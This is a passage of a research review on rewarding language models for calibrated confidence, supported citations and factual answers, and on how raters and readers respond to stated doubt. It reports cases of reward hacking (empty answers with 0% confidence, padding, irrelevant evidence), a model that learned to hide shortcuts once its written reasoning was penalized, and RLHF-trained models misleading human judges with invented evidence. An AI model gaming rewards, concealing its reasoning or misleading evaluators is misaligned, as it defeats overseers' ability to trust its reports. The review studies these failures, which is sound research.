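In the worst case, the model gives nearly the same confidence every time. Finlay and colleagues tested a comparison method that asked for confidence only before the reasoning. Their larger model then had a calibration error of 0.023 on mathematics, about as good as CALIBER's, but an AUROC of 0.508, no better than chance. The early confidence collapsed in CALIBER too when they trained all the rewards together. All attempts at a question share the same target for early confidence, so its rewards hardly differ and the other rewards outweigh them. They had to train the early confidence alone first, for 400 of the smaller model's 500 steps.

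Wang and colleagues' remedy, CalibSFT, fine-tunes the model before reinforcement learning so that it uses the whole confidence scale. They sample 50 responses per question and give each a target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and that response's own result. For example, if the model gets a question right 80% of the time, a wrong answer would get 40% and a right one 90%. They balance the data so that every target is equally common, and train the model to imitate the reasoning only in right responses. Starting RLCR from this model lowered the calibration error from 0.14 to 0.09 on mathematics and from 0.31 to 0.18 on eight general datasets. Accuracy rose by nearly 2 points on both. CalibSFT also improved calibration with the other four reward methods they tried.

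Fine-tuning alone lowered AUROC on the general datasets from 0.66 to 0.61. The reinforcement learning that followed raised it to 0.71.

Fine-tuning before reinforcement learning can also lower accuracy. Damani and colleagues gave their mathematics model 500 examples of uncertainty analysis written by DeepSeek-R1, a larger model, because its own analyses were vague. After RLCR training, this version was the best calibrated, but its accuracy on unfamiliar subjects was 43.8%, against 50.9% without the examples. Its responses showed that it often worked out the right answer and then wrote an unrelated number in the answer space, as if every question were a mathematics problem. Adding one line to the prompt to warn against this raised accuracy to 49.8%. Most of the drop therefore came from this formatting error, not from lost knowledge as the researchers had first suspected. Anyone comparing these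 methods should check for it.

### Reading confidence from inside the model

Bunching affects the number a model writes, but the model often has better information than that number suggests. When a model writes "90", it has chosen from a range of possible numbers, each with its own probability. Fan and colleagues averaged over the possible digits instead of using the one the model picked. For the correctness-only model, this raised AUROC on mathematics from 0.78 to 0.86, higher than the 0.83 of RLCR's written confidence. Calibration error barely changed, remaining at 0.19.

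The paper's own method, CREDO, replaces the written confidence number with the model's relative probability for two reserved tokens, one for high confidence and one for low. The optimiser can adjust this value directly, without the model first having to try out a better number. On mathematics, CREDO gave 372 possible cut-off points, compared with 15 for RLCR. When it answered only the half of the problems it was most confident about, it got 98.6% right, compared with 95.2% for RLCR.

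CoCal, a method from Ni and colleagues, trains the model with the ordinary reward and trains a small separate network to predict from the model's internal activations whether each answer will turn out right. Across five mathematics tests, CoCal had a calibration error of 0.10 and an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.11 and 0.86 for RLCR. The network runs in less than a thousandth of the time the model needs to write the response, and it can't harm the model's accuracy because it doesn't change the model.

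The results on unfamiliar subjects are mixed. Ni and colleagues report that CoCal's advantage over RLCR grows when a model trained on mathematics answers factual questions. But Bani-Harouni and colleagues found that a probe was only slightly better calibrated than their trained model's own statements on trivia, and worse on medical questions. Its calibration error there was 0.21, against 0.11 for the statements. Wu and colleagues tested a value estimate that one training algorithm produces as a by-product. On mathematics, it had the lowest calibration error of all their methods, at 0.06. On SimpleQA, its error was 0.67, against 0.46 for the written confidence, though its AUROC was slightly higher.

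Read-outs of this kind suit software that has to decide which answers to pass on to a person, but they are less useful to someone reading the answer. Ni and colleagues acknowledge that CoCal needs access to the model's internals and does not directly improve the confidence the model expresses.

### Giving safe wrong answers

Rewarding only calibration can lead a model to stop answering questions. Damani and colleagues tested this by taking a model already trained for accuracy and rewarding it only with the Brier score. It soon wrote empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence. Its accuracy fell to 0% and its calibration error to 0.00, so anyone who saw only the calibration error would have thought the training had worked perfectly.

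A guessing game tested whether a model would exploit the flaw in the logarithmic score. The model saw up to five random draws from five options and had to predict the next one, but it could also enter −1 with 0% confidence. When the logarithmic score was added to the correctness reward, the model entered −1 nearly every time. With RLCR's Brier score, it made real guesses and got 34% right. On HotpotQA, the model trained with the logarithmic score did not collapse into this behavior, and its accuracy was 59.5%, a little below RLCR's 62.1%. Whether a model learns to give deliberately wrong answers with 0% confidence seems to depend on how often it faces questions it will probably get wrong.

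Developers can keep the calibration reward from harming the answers by applying it only to the confidence, as Bani-Harouni and colleagues do. When Damani and colleagues did this with their accuracy-trained model, it kept its accuracy and had a calibration error of 0.08, but its AUROC was just 0.53. They suspect that the earlier training had left the model with too little variety to learn from, which fits the explanation for bunching. Bani-Harouni and colleagues started from a general assistant instead and did not have this problem.

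Even a sound reward barely penalizes wrong answers given with low confidence. The made-up award winner at 25% confidence loses the model only 0.06 points. The RLCR model got 88% of SimpleQA wrong, about the same as before, so anyone who copies its answers without the confidence scores is no better off. Those scores were also inconsistent. When Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to one question and added up the confidence in each different answer, the total was often above 100% on datasets other than HotpotQA, although only one answer could be right.

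### The risk of scoring what a model admits

RLCR scores the model's stated confidence but not the reasons the model gives for it. In one mathematics problem, the task was to count the different films that five friends had watched, some all together and others in smaller groups. The RLCR model answered 71 instead of 63 because it did not subtract the films that the smaller groups had shared. Its written analysis did not mention this error. The model instead expressed doubt about the phrase "Every other movie they watched was different" and gave 60% confidence. The optimiser treats the response as a whole, so it can reinforce an irrelevant doubt if the stated confidence scores well.

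A training run at Google suggests that it is dangerous to fix this by scoring the written reasoning too. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes how a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, so the drop didn't mean that it took fewer. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

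A proper scoring rule for confidence doesn't create the same incentive to hide doubt, because a model that understates its uncertainty loses points whenever it is wrong. The danger comes from scoring an admission of doubt without checking whether the answer was correct, for instance when raters mark down answers that mention a weakness, or when a filter penalizes phrases like "I'm guessing". The model can avoid the penalty by still guessing but not saying so.

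## Experiments: rewarding citations and supported claims

Calibration rewards need a single known right answer, which questions that call for long answers rarely have. Developers can instead have a checker compare each claim with a web page and reward the model for the share of claims that pass. This teaches models to cite more accurately and make fewer false claims, but a model can also raise its score by saying less, drifting off topic or choosing evidence that is easy to match.

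### Scoring an answer claim by claim

Suppose a user asks about the Eiffel Tower and the model replies: "The tower opened in 1889 [1]. It is about 330 metres tall [2]. It was the world's tallest structure until 1930 [3]." The first cited page gives the opening date and the second gives the height, but the third only lists ticket prices. All three claims are true, but the third citation doesn't support its claim.

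To score the answer, one language model splits it into claims and another, the judge, compares each claim with its source. The simplest reward is the fraction of claims that are supported, which here is two out of three, or 0.67.

Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, use a more detailed version. For each claim, the judge gives a support score *r* (1 for full support, 0.5 for partial, 0 for none) and a relevance score *p* (1 or 0). If a claim has no citation but needs one, *r* is 0. The claim's score is

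$$f = \frac{2rp}{r+p}$$

or 0 if both are zero. The reward is 0.6 times the average of *f*, plus 0.4 times the share of citations that lead to text the model actually retrieved. The Eiffel Tower answer scores 0.6 × 0.67 + 0.4, or 0.80. Removing the bad citation wouldn't help, because the claim would still need one. Finding a better page would raise the score to 1, but so would deleting the claim, which is easier. An answer whose citations are all real but irrelevant still earns 0.4.

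For other rewards, the checker ignores the citations and compares the claims with pages it finds itself. The table shows how four rewards would score three versions of the answer, assuming the checker finds pages with the right facts.

| Reward | As written | Third claim deleted | "1930" changed to "1950" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of claims supported by the cited page | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| DR Tulu's citation reward | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
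| Supported claims, divided by all claims plus one | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 1 if no page contradicts the answer, otherwise 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The citation rewards don't distinguish the true date from the false one, because the ticket page supports neither. The other two rewards detect the false date but not the bad citation.

### WebGPT and GopherCite

Early systems relied on human raters instead of automatic judges. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton et al., 2021) describes an OpenAI version of GPT-3 that could search the web, follow links and save quotations as references. Raters compared about 21,500 pairs of answers, and OpenAI trained a reward model to predict which answer they would prefer. The raters' instructions emphasised relevance, coherence and trustworthy references, but the reward model scored each answer as a whole.

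The best version of WebGPT was trained to imitate human demonstrations, without reinforcement learning. It wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. Raters preferred its answers to the demonstrators' own 56% of the time and, with the references removed, to the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time.

WebGPT's answer to a question about smashing a mirror gave the risks as cuts and angry bystanders, not bad luck. But another answer relied on an unreliable source for the claim that thinking can make a wish come true. Nakano and colleagues warn that their training encourages a model to cherry-pick references that raters will find convincing, even if those references don't reflect the evidence fairly.

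*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes DeepMind's GopherCite, a 280-billion-parameter model that backed each answer with a quotation. Software ensured that the quotation was exact. Raters marked whether the answer was plausible and whether the quotation was enough to show that the whole answer was true. The reward model learned from these marks and from the raters' preferences.

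Answers met both standards 80% of the time on factual questions and 67% of the time on questions that called for an explanation. When the system declined to answer the third of the questions it was least sure about, these figures rose to 90% and 80%. However, the system treated all search results as trustworthy, and it sometimes picked misleading quotations even from authoritative sources.

### Rewarding factual long answers

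Automatic judges made it practical to score every answer during reinforcement learning. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to write long answers from memory, while a checker searched the web for evidence about each claim. Their reward is

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda\log(1+F) + \mu B$$

where *T* is the number of claims and *F* the number with support. *B* is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one from a reference model, and 0 otherwise. The three terms reward accuracy, detail and relevance, and λ and μ set the weights of the last two. The table averages results over six tests. The last column shows how often GPT-4o preferred the answer to the original model's.

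| Reward | Claims with support | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| Accuracy only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Accuracy and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Accuracy and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, little weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, more weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

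Rewarding accuracy and detail produced the best claim scores but the least popular answers. The model padded its answers with true but general statements. When asked who Leon Wildes was, a model in an early experiment identified him as an immigration attorney and then listed facts about immigration law. The relevance term largely fixed this, and the researchers' main model leaves out the detail term.

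They also warn that a model can score well by saying very little. That didn't happen in these runs, perhaps because dividing by *T* + 1 gives a lone correct claim only 0.5 but ten correct claims 0.91. Fine-tuning on the most accurate of ten sampled answers did have this effect, cutting the number of supported claims from 23.5 to 17.5.

The final evaluation used different judge models from those used in training, but the same basic method of checking claims. No human checked the results, partly because checking one long answer costs an estimated $4. Some of the measured improvement could therefore come from errors that both sets of judges miss.

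Other researchers have added different terms to the reward. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes rewards for general quality and format, and a penalty for excessive length. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) rewards both a correct answer and the average support for each sentence of the model's reasoning. This is riskier, because scoring the written reasoning may teach a model to leave things out, as Google's accidental penalty seems to have done.

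### All-or-nothing rewards

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* that partial credit is part of the problem. Their checker compares the whole answer with retrieved pages and gives a reward of 1 if it finds no contradiction and 0 otherwise, so a model can't make up for a false claim by adding true ones. The table shows their results for Qwen3-8B, including AlpacaEval, a test in which a judge model rates how helpful answers are.

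| Reward | Wrong claims, long answers | Wrong answers, short questions | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| General quality, scored by a judge | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 |
| Share of claims with support | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| All or nothing | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

The judge of general quality was poor at checking facts. When the researchers corrected a factual error in one answer, the answer's rating rose by only 0.1 on a ten-point scale.

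All-or-nothing training cut the average number of claims in a biography from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims barely changed (8.8 before and 8.6 after). On PopQA, a set of questions about mostly obscure facts, the trained model declined to answer 55% of the questions, and its accuracy on those it answered rose from 22% to 40%. When told to guess, it did as well as before training, so it hadn't lost the knowledge.

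However, this reward doesn't favor the right amount of abstention. "I don't know" earns 1, while an answer with a 90% chance of being right earns 0.9 on average, so a model trained only to maximize this reward would always decline. A separate penalty for drifting too far from the original model prevents this. When that penalty was too weak, the model wrote short, uninformative answers, and tripling it solved the problem. The researchers also stopped training if any general benchmark fell by more than 10%. How often the model declines therefore depends on these settings rather than on how much an error would harm the user.

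There are two other reasons for caution. The checker looks only for contradictions, so an invented detail passes if the retrieved pages don't mention it. And as far as the paper describes it, the rival reward in the table was the claim score alone, without the relevance term that had fixed the same problem at Meta. The results are good evidence against using only the share of supported claims as the reward, but weaker evidence against partial credit in general.

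### Citation rewards for search agents

A search agent is a model that looks for pages over many steps before it answers. Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, trained agents on questions that require a chain of facts, such as which university the architect of a certain museum attended. A language model first breaks the question into separate facts to establish. A fact counts only if it meets three conditions:

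- The answer names every person or thing involved, including the architect.
- The cited pages support the fact.
- The fact connects to the final answer, directly or through other supported facts.

The reward for one attempt is

$$R = 0.7\,c + 0.3\,c\,e$$

where *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *e* is the share of facts established, divided by the best share among the attempts at that question. A right answer with the best evidence earns 1, a right answer with half as much earns 0.85, and a wrong answer earns nothing.

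Compared with rewarding right answers alone, this raised average accuracy over four tests by 8.0 points for a model with 4 billion parameters and by 6.0 points for one with 30 billion, both at the longest browsing limit. On a sample of hard questions with about ten facts each, the larger model's cited pages also supported more of the facts, an average of 6.6 compared with 5.3 after training on right answers alone. Before any reinforcement learning, they supported 6.2, so rewarding only right answers had made the evidence worse.

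Agents exploit the reward when these conditions are missing. Without the third condition, the smaller model learned to find people and things that fitted individual facts but had nothing to do with its answer, and its average accuracy fell from 36.6% to 31.9%. Giving credit for evidence even when the answer was wrong lowered accuracy to 27.1%, below the 28.7% from rewarding right answers alone. Zhang and colleagues also count at most 20 cited pages, to stop an agent from citing everything it finds. But the judge reads all the cited pages together, so a fact can pass even if the citation next to it points to the wrong page.

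DR Tulu, an agent with 8 billion parameters, writes whole research reports. Shao and colleagues trained it with the citation reward described earlier and a list of criteria for each question. During training, another model compares the agent's latest reports and adds new criteria, including penalties for unwanted behavior. These can penalize copying retrieved text word for word, which makes claims very easy to match to their sources. On a test of scientific questions, reinforcement learning raised citation precision (roughly, whether citations are relevant) from 65.3% to 90.5% and citation recall (roughly, whether claims have the support they need) from 51.6% to 71.6%.

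The citation reward may have contributed little. Shao and colleagues split one training run at step 650, keeping the citation reward in one branch and dropping it from the other. At step 1,300, the branches scored 86.4 and 86.7 on the same test, half of which measures citations. Both branches had already trained with the reward for 650 steps, so it may still have been needed to teach the agent to cite well. But once an agent cites well, broader criteria seem to be enough to keep it doing so.

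### Rewarding the quality of the source

None of these automatic rewards gives extra credit for a better source, but a few recent ones do. *SLMs as Multi-Agent Routers* (2026) trains a small model to choose which search agent should handle a question, and part of the reward is a "Trust" score for the credibility of the results. A language model assigns this score, so its ratings of sources affect the training.

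Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, built a more detailed reward. A judge asks up to six questions in order and stops at the first failure:

1. Does a main claim cite a relevant page?
2. Do at least two cited sources support it?
3. Do those sources have independent origins?
4. If the retrieved pages disagree, does the answer acknowledge this?
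5. Does the answer say which sources disagree or, if they all agree, avoid claiming too much or too little?
6. If there is a conflict, does the answer properly weigh how authoritative, recent and consistent the sources are?

The label is the number of the failed question, or 7 if the answer passes, and the reward is (label − 1)/6. The researchers first applied these questions to 256 answers from Tencent's Yuanbao search assistant that had all passed a correctness check. A third cited several pages that repeated the same original source, another 12.5% overlooked a conflict between pages, and only a third passed every question.

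They then trained Qwen3-8B to write answers from a fixed set of pages for each question. According to an independent judge, the average label rose from 2.83 to 4.19. Much of this gain came from basic citing, as the share of answers that failed the first question fell from 36% to 4%. Among answers that reached the third question, the share that failed it fell only from 43% to 35%, so the model still often treated copies as independent evidence. The share of answers with a perfect label doubled, but only to 9.8%.

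Oddly, this reward can score a claim higher for having two mediocre sources than for having one excellent source, such as an official register. A claim with only one source fails the second question and earns 0.17. A source's authority counts only at the sixth question, where the judge takes it from a label attached to each page, so someone still has to rate the sources. Zhao and colleagues note that their data is mainly Chinese and that they measure how well an answer uses the retrieved pages, not whether it is true. Their method is still a clear advance on matching claims to pages, because it penalizes answers that ignore contrary evidence.

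### Did the source cause the claim?

A citation can support a claim without being the reason the model made it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) gives the example of a model that is asked for the capital of Germany, answers "Berlin" from its training, and then cites a page that confirms it. The citation is correct, but the paper calls it unfaithful because the answer doesn't depend on the page. This is usually called post-rationalization, and it can also produce wrong citations, such as one to a page about Berlin's nightlife that mentions the city without identifying it as the capital.

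Checking for support can't detect post-rationalization, because the claim matches the page whether or not the model used the page to produce it. A more direct test is to change or remove the cited page and see whether the answer changes. This test needs a control, such as changing a page the model didn't cite, because almost any change to a prompt can affect the output.

In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) added a control to an existing test of this kind of dependence and compared an ordinary assistant model with three search agents trained from it using rewards for correct answers. On questions based on Wikipedia, about one citation in seven was unfaithful. Two of the agents post-rationalized about as often as the original model, and the third did so slightly more often. This is unsurprising, since a correct answer receives the same reward whether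 the model read the page or remembered the fact.

Rewards for supported citations don't solve this either. GopherCite wrote its answer before its quotation, and Menick and colleagues say they didn't try to ensure that the quotation was the model's real reason. *SOAR* (2026) tries to fix this by separating what the model recalls from what it retrieves. The model declares which of the two each reasoning step relies on, and the reward checks that the step matches the declared source. But a model could still declare a page as its source while relying on memory, so the method also needs a test of whether changing the page changes the answer.

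As with citations from memory, the cause matters little to a reader checking a simple fact, but it matters more when the evidence is mixed. A model that chooses an answer first and then looks for a matching page will tend to miss pages that disagree, and its citations will give the false impression that it weighed the evidence. It may also repeat an outdated answer after the evidence has changed.

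### When the checker is wrong

All of these rewards depend on a checker that makes mistakes. Zhang and colleagues found that their judge assessed 95.1% of 164 facts correctly when compared with human assessments. But the answers came from a model before reinforcement learning. A model trained against the judge may learn to write the kinds of answers the judge gets wrong, so developers should repeat this comparison late in training.

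As with rewards for right answers, random mistakes in judging seem to do limited damage. When Shao and colleagues replaced their GPT-4.1 judges with the much weaker Qwen3-8B, the average score after 1,000 steps fell only from 59.6 to 58.3, still well above the 53.9 before reinforcement learning. Consistent mistakes are more dangerous. When Chen, Asai and colleagues had their checker rate factuality from 0 to 10 instead of pass or fail, the model learned to write in styles that received higher ratings.

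Some weaknesses are in the judge's instructions. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) tells its judge to count a cited passage as relevant if it supports "some key points" of a claim, so a sentence with one real detail and one invented one could pass. One of the evaluation prompts in *DR Tulu* is even more lenient, telling the judge to accept a source as support when only its title is available and the title suggests that it is relevant.

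Training a special checker can introduce new biases. In Zhao and colleagues' early data, about 81% of the examples of badly weighed evidence used emphatic or absolute language. A checker trained on them could have learned to penalize a confident tone instead of poor judgement about sources. A model trained against that checker could then have raised its score just by sounding less sure. The researchers rewrote the examples in a neutral tone to prevent this.

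## Studies of human raters and readers

Zhao and colleagues had to stop their checker from penalizing confident language. Checkers that learn from human preferences tend to penalize doubt instead, so the habits of human raters affect how a model talks about uncertainty. Readers' habits matter too, because an accurate statement of confidence doesn't help someone who misreads it.

### How comparisons become a reward

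Developers collect thousands of raters' choices between two answers and train a reward model to predict them by giving each answer a score *r*. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, give the usual training loss:

$$-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}), \qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The function σ turns the gap between two scores into the predicted chance that a rater prefers the first answer. A gap of 0 means 50%, and a gap of 2 means 88%.

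The loss does not depend on why the rater chose an answer. Suppose raters compare plain and hedged versions of the same answers and pick the plain one 60% of the time. The loss is then lowest when plain answers score ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.405, higher than hedged ones. Reinforcement learning can amplify this mild preference. Developers usually add a penalty, with weight β, for drifting from the starting model, and the best strategy then multiplies the odds of a plain answer by $e^{0.405/\beta}$. If β is 0.1, the odds rise about 58-fold. A model that used to hedge half of its answers would hedge fewer than 2% of them, even though raters preferred the hedge 40% of the time.

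### Calibration before and after post-training

The best-known measurement comes from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). On a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the calibration error of the model's probabilities for the answer letters rose from 0.007 after pretraining to 0.074 after post-training. Both figures describe the model's internal probabilities, not confidence it stated to a user.

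Later models show the same pattern. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) tested open models on 22,267 factual questions. Post-training raised the calibration error from 0.018 to 0.262 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.017 to 0.264 for Mistral-Nemo-12B. Before post-training, the models gave wrong answers with high confidence on at most 0.5% of the questions. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared six models with their post-trained versions. On average, post-training added 3.7 percentage points to accuracy and 13.1 to calibration error. Putting the questions in a chat format, which is how most people use these models, added another 2.7 points to calibration error.

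These comparisons don't show which part of post-training worsens calibration. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared versions of one model, Mistral 7B, from different stages of training. The pretrained version and a version fine-tuned on example answers were better calibrated than a version that was also trained on preferences. This fits the theory of pretraining, since only the first two versions learned purely by predicting text.

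Training does not always harm calibration. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) found that fine-tuning on instructions worsened many measures of calibration but may have improved some of them on questions without a fixed list of options. The experiments that rewarded calibration also show that reinforcement learning can improve it. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that ordinary training harms calibration mainly because developers don't usually measure it.

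### Do raters penalize doubt?

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, looked for expressions of certainty and doubt in four preference datasets, including the comparisons that OpenAI collected for WebGPT. Expressions of doubt were slightly more common in rejected texts than in chosen ones (5.02% against 4.47%), and so were emphatic expressions of certainty such as "I'm certain" (2.95% against 2.72%). Raters preferred plain statements without either. These differences are small, and the hedged answers may also have been worse in other ways, so the datasets alone don't prove that raters dislike doubt itself.

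The bias was much larger in a reward model trained on these datasets. Zhou and colleagues gave it questions about capital cities, each followed only by the opening words of an answer, such as "I think it's". Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, confident ones 0.82 and doubtful ones −1.86. By the formula above, the gap between plain and doubtful openings corresponds to a predicted preference of more than 99% for the plain ones. The test is artificial because the openings contain no answer, but it separates the wording from the content.

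Leng and colleagues took pairs of answers from a standard test of reward models and added a random confidence score to each answer, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3). When the two answers were identical, the reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the one with the high score, even if raters had rejected that answer. They also found that language models mostly stated high confidence after preference training, but used more of the scale before it.

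Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, found that a bias against hedged answers persists in newer reward models, including the one that led a major ranking at the time. They compared "The answer is X" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X". All five models preferred a direct wrong answer to a hedged wrong one. When the right answer was hedged and the wrong one wasn't, the models' accuracy at picking the right answer fell by an average of 22.6%.

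Leng and colleagues developed a partial fix by retraining the reward model to favor high confidence on answers that raters had chosen and low confidence on answers they had rejected. For Llama 3 8B on school mathematics problems, calibration error was 6.4 percentage points lower and accuracy 2.7 points higher than with standard preference training. But the method treats a rater's choice as a sign of quality, so if raters prefer a popular myth, the model will learn to be confident in it.

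Fein and colleagues found the direction in each reward model's internal activations that separates hedged answers from direct ones, and removed it. This reduced the penalty for hedging in all five models without lowering their average accuracy on a general test. A similar correction for stated confidence levels was less reliable. At full strength, it raised the correlation between preferred confidence and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 in one model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another.

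### Can training make wrong answers more convincing?

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on human approval, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), produces better answers or just more persuasive ones. One model answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers. Its reward came from either a general reward model or one trained on judgements of similar arguments. Another model wrote computer programs, and its reward imitated the simple tests that people tend to run. After training, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge each program.

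| Task and reward | Rise in approval, percentage points | Judgements that were wrong | Wrong outputs that people approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Stories, specialised reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Accuracy barely changed, so nearly all of the extra approval was undeserved. The trained model had become better at inventing evidence and making consistent arguments for wrong answers.

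However, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later checked the code and report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the software had cut the stories so short during training that the model couldn't have known the answer to about 86% to 88% of the questions. The reward model never saw the stories, so the model being trained could raise its reward only by sounding right.

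Chandna and colleagues reran the version with the general reward model, using a newer language model and giving both models the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the gain came from access to the full text. They also found that the software had truncated about a third of the programming problems. They didn't repeat the human study or rerun the other two versions. Wen and colleagues reply that the restrictions were deliberate, because real raters often can't read everything either.

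We can therefore infer little about ordinary preference training from the percentages in the table, but they show what can happen when neither the model nor the reward model can check an answer. The human judges had access to the full story, but three minutes wasn't enough time for them to resist the more persuasive arguments.

### How readers respond to stated confidence

Zhou and colleagues also studied readers by showing 25 people in the United States difficult questions about capital cities, each with the beginning of an answer from an AI called Marvin. The participants had to decide whether to rely on Marvin or look up the answer. They relied on Marvin nearly 90% of the time, whether the opening expressed confidence or didn't mention it. When the opening expressed doubt, they looked up the answer about 90% of the time.

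Three further groups played 50 rounds and learned after each one whether they had made the right decision. The first group, for whom Marvin's wording was always accurate, decided correctly 97% of the time. For the second group, Marvin gave five confident wrong answers in the first 20 rounds. They decided correctly 76% of the time in those rounds and only 86% afterwards, even though Marvin's wording was accurate from then on. For the third group, Marvin gave five doubtful right answers instead. They decided correctly 66% of the time in the first 20 rounds and 98% afterwards, so understated confidence did more harm at first, but the players recovered fully.

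The groups were small, and the researchers excluded the lowest-scoring fifth of participants. The game was also easier than real use because, apart from the deliberate mistakes, an answer that opened with doubt was always wrong. In real use, someone who reads "I'm fairly sure" from a well-calibrated model has to decide what to do with an answer that might have a 70% chance of being right.

Phrases between certainty and doubt are also harder to interpret. Zhou and colleagues found that people varied widely in how much they relied on them. Psychologists have long studied how people interpret phrases such as "very unlikely" and "almost certain" in medicine, law and intelligence work. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) describes such phrases as imprecise but simple and effective.

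Steyvers and colleagues asked 301 people to read an AI's explanation of its answer and estimate the chance that the answer was right. With ordinary explanations, the readers' estimates had an AUROC of about 0.59 to 0.60, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' internal confidence.

In a second experiment, the explanations included "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Readers' estimates rose with the confidence of the phrase, whichever model had written the explanation. The researchers then kept only the cases where the phrase matched the model's internal confidence. In these cases, readers' estimates were better calibrated and better separated right answers from wrong ones. But matching the phrases didn't help readers answer the multiple-choice questions correctly, because they mostly lacked the knowledge to improve on the AI's choice. A warning is therefore most useful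 to someone who can look up the answer or ask an expert.

### Length and citations

In the second experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, readers trusted answers more when the explanations were long (typically 64 to 115 words) than when they were short (24 to 34 words). The long explanations did not make readers better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations, compared with 0.57 when they saw a single sentence containing only the answer and the confidence phrase.

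Users also tend to vote for longer answers. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected about 12,000 votes from people who compared pairs of AI systems with web search on their own questions. Length had one of the strongest links with preference, though the link was less than half as strong for simple factual questions. Developers can overcorrect for this. Fein and colleagues found that several newer reward models penalized length so much that they sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a longer right one.

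Users in Search Arena also preferred answers with more citations. For about 800 conversations, Miroyan and colleagues had a language model check whether each cited page supported its claim. On a scale where 0 means no link with users' votes, supporting citations scored 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27. Contradicting citations had no clear effect. A reward model trained on these votes could therefore learn to reward an irrelevant citation almost as much as a supporting one. Answers that cited social media did slightly better than average, while those that cited Wikipedia did slightly worse, possibly because Wikipedia is poorly suited to questions about recent events.

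These are correlations, and they come from the general public. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) found a different result among researchers who compared answers to scientific questions and had access to the cited sources. The analysis covers 12,249 comparisons from one dataset and 169 from another, and accounts for answer length. An increase of one standard deviation in the number of citations lowered an answer's chance of being preferred by 3.5 percentage points in the larger dataset and 6.5 in the smaller. Citing a wider range of sources raised it by 1.8 and 11.7 points, respectively. In the smaller dataset, mismatches between the citations in the text and the reference list lowered it by 10.1 points.

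Replacing human raters with language models doesn't solve the problem. Hou and colleagues gave the same comparisons to four AI judges that had no access to the sources, and none clearly penalized the mismatches. Scrambling the words in the cited titles made all four judges noticeably less likely to choose an answer. Swapping the web addresses between references, which would send a reader to the wrong pages, lowered an answer's chance of winning by only 2 to 4 points.

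### Writing for the way people read

Readers take plain statements as confident, so a model should express doubt without being asked and use plain statements only when it is very likely to be right. It should also keep answers it is unsure of short, because a long explanation can undo the effect of "I'm not sure".

Developers also need to know how readers interpret the phrases a model uses to express confidence. They could show readers answers containing "probably" or "somewhat sure", record how likely readers think each answer is to be right, and train the model to use each phrase at the matching level of confidence. Zhou and colleagues suggest a similar test for each setting where a model will be used, since people may interpret the same words differently in a medical tool and a trivia game. Their participants all lived in the United States, so developers would need to repeat the tests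 for other languages and cultures.

The results from the Marvin game give some support to rules such as BAS, which penalize overconfidence more than underconfidence. The drawback is that readers ignore good answers when they see too much doubt. Such rules make most sense for an assistant that people use many times, because early overconfidence can distort how they read everything that follows.

### The cost of better raters

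Raters who check the evidence can penalize errors that a quick reader misses, such as a citation that doesn't support its claim. Hou and colleagues warn that even experts take shortcuts when they judge citations, and they recommend clear criteria and tools that show raters the relevant passages. AI judges should also have access to the sources.

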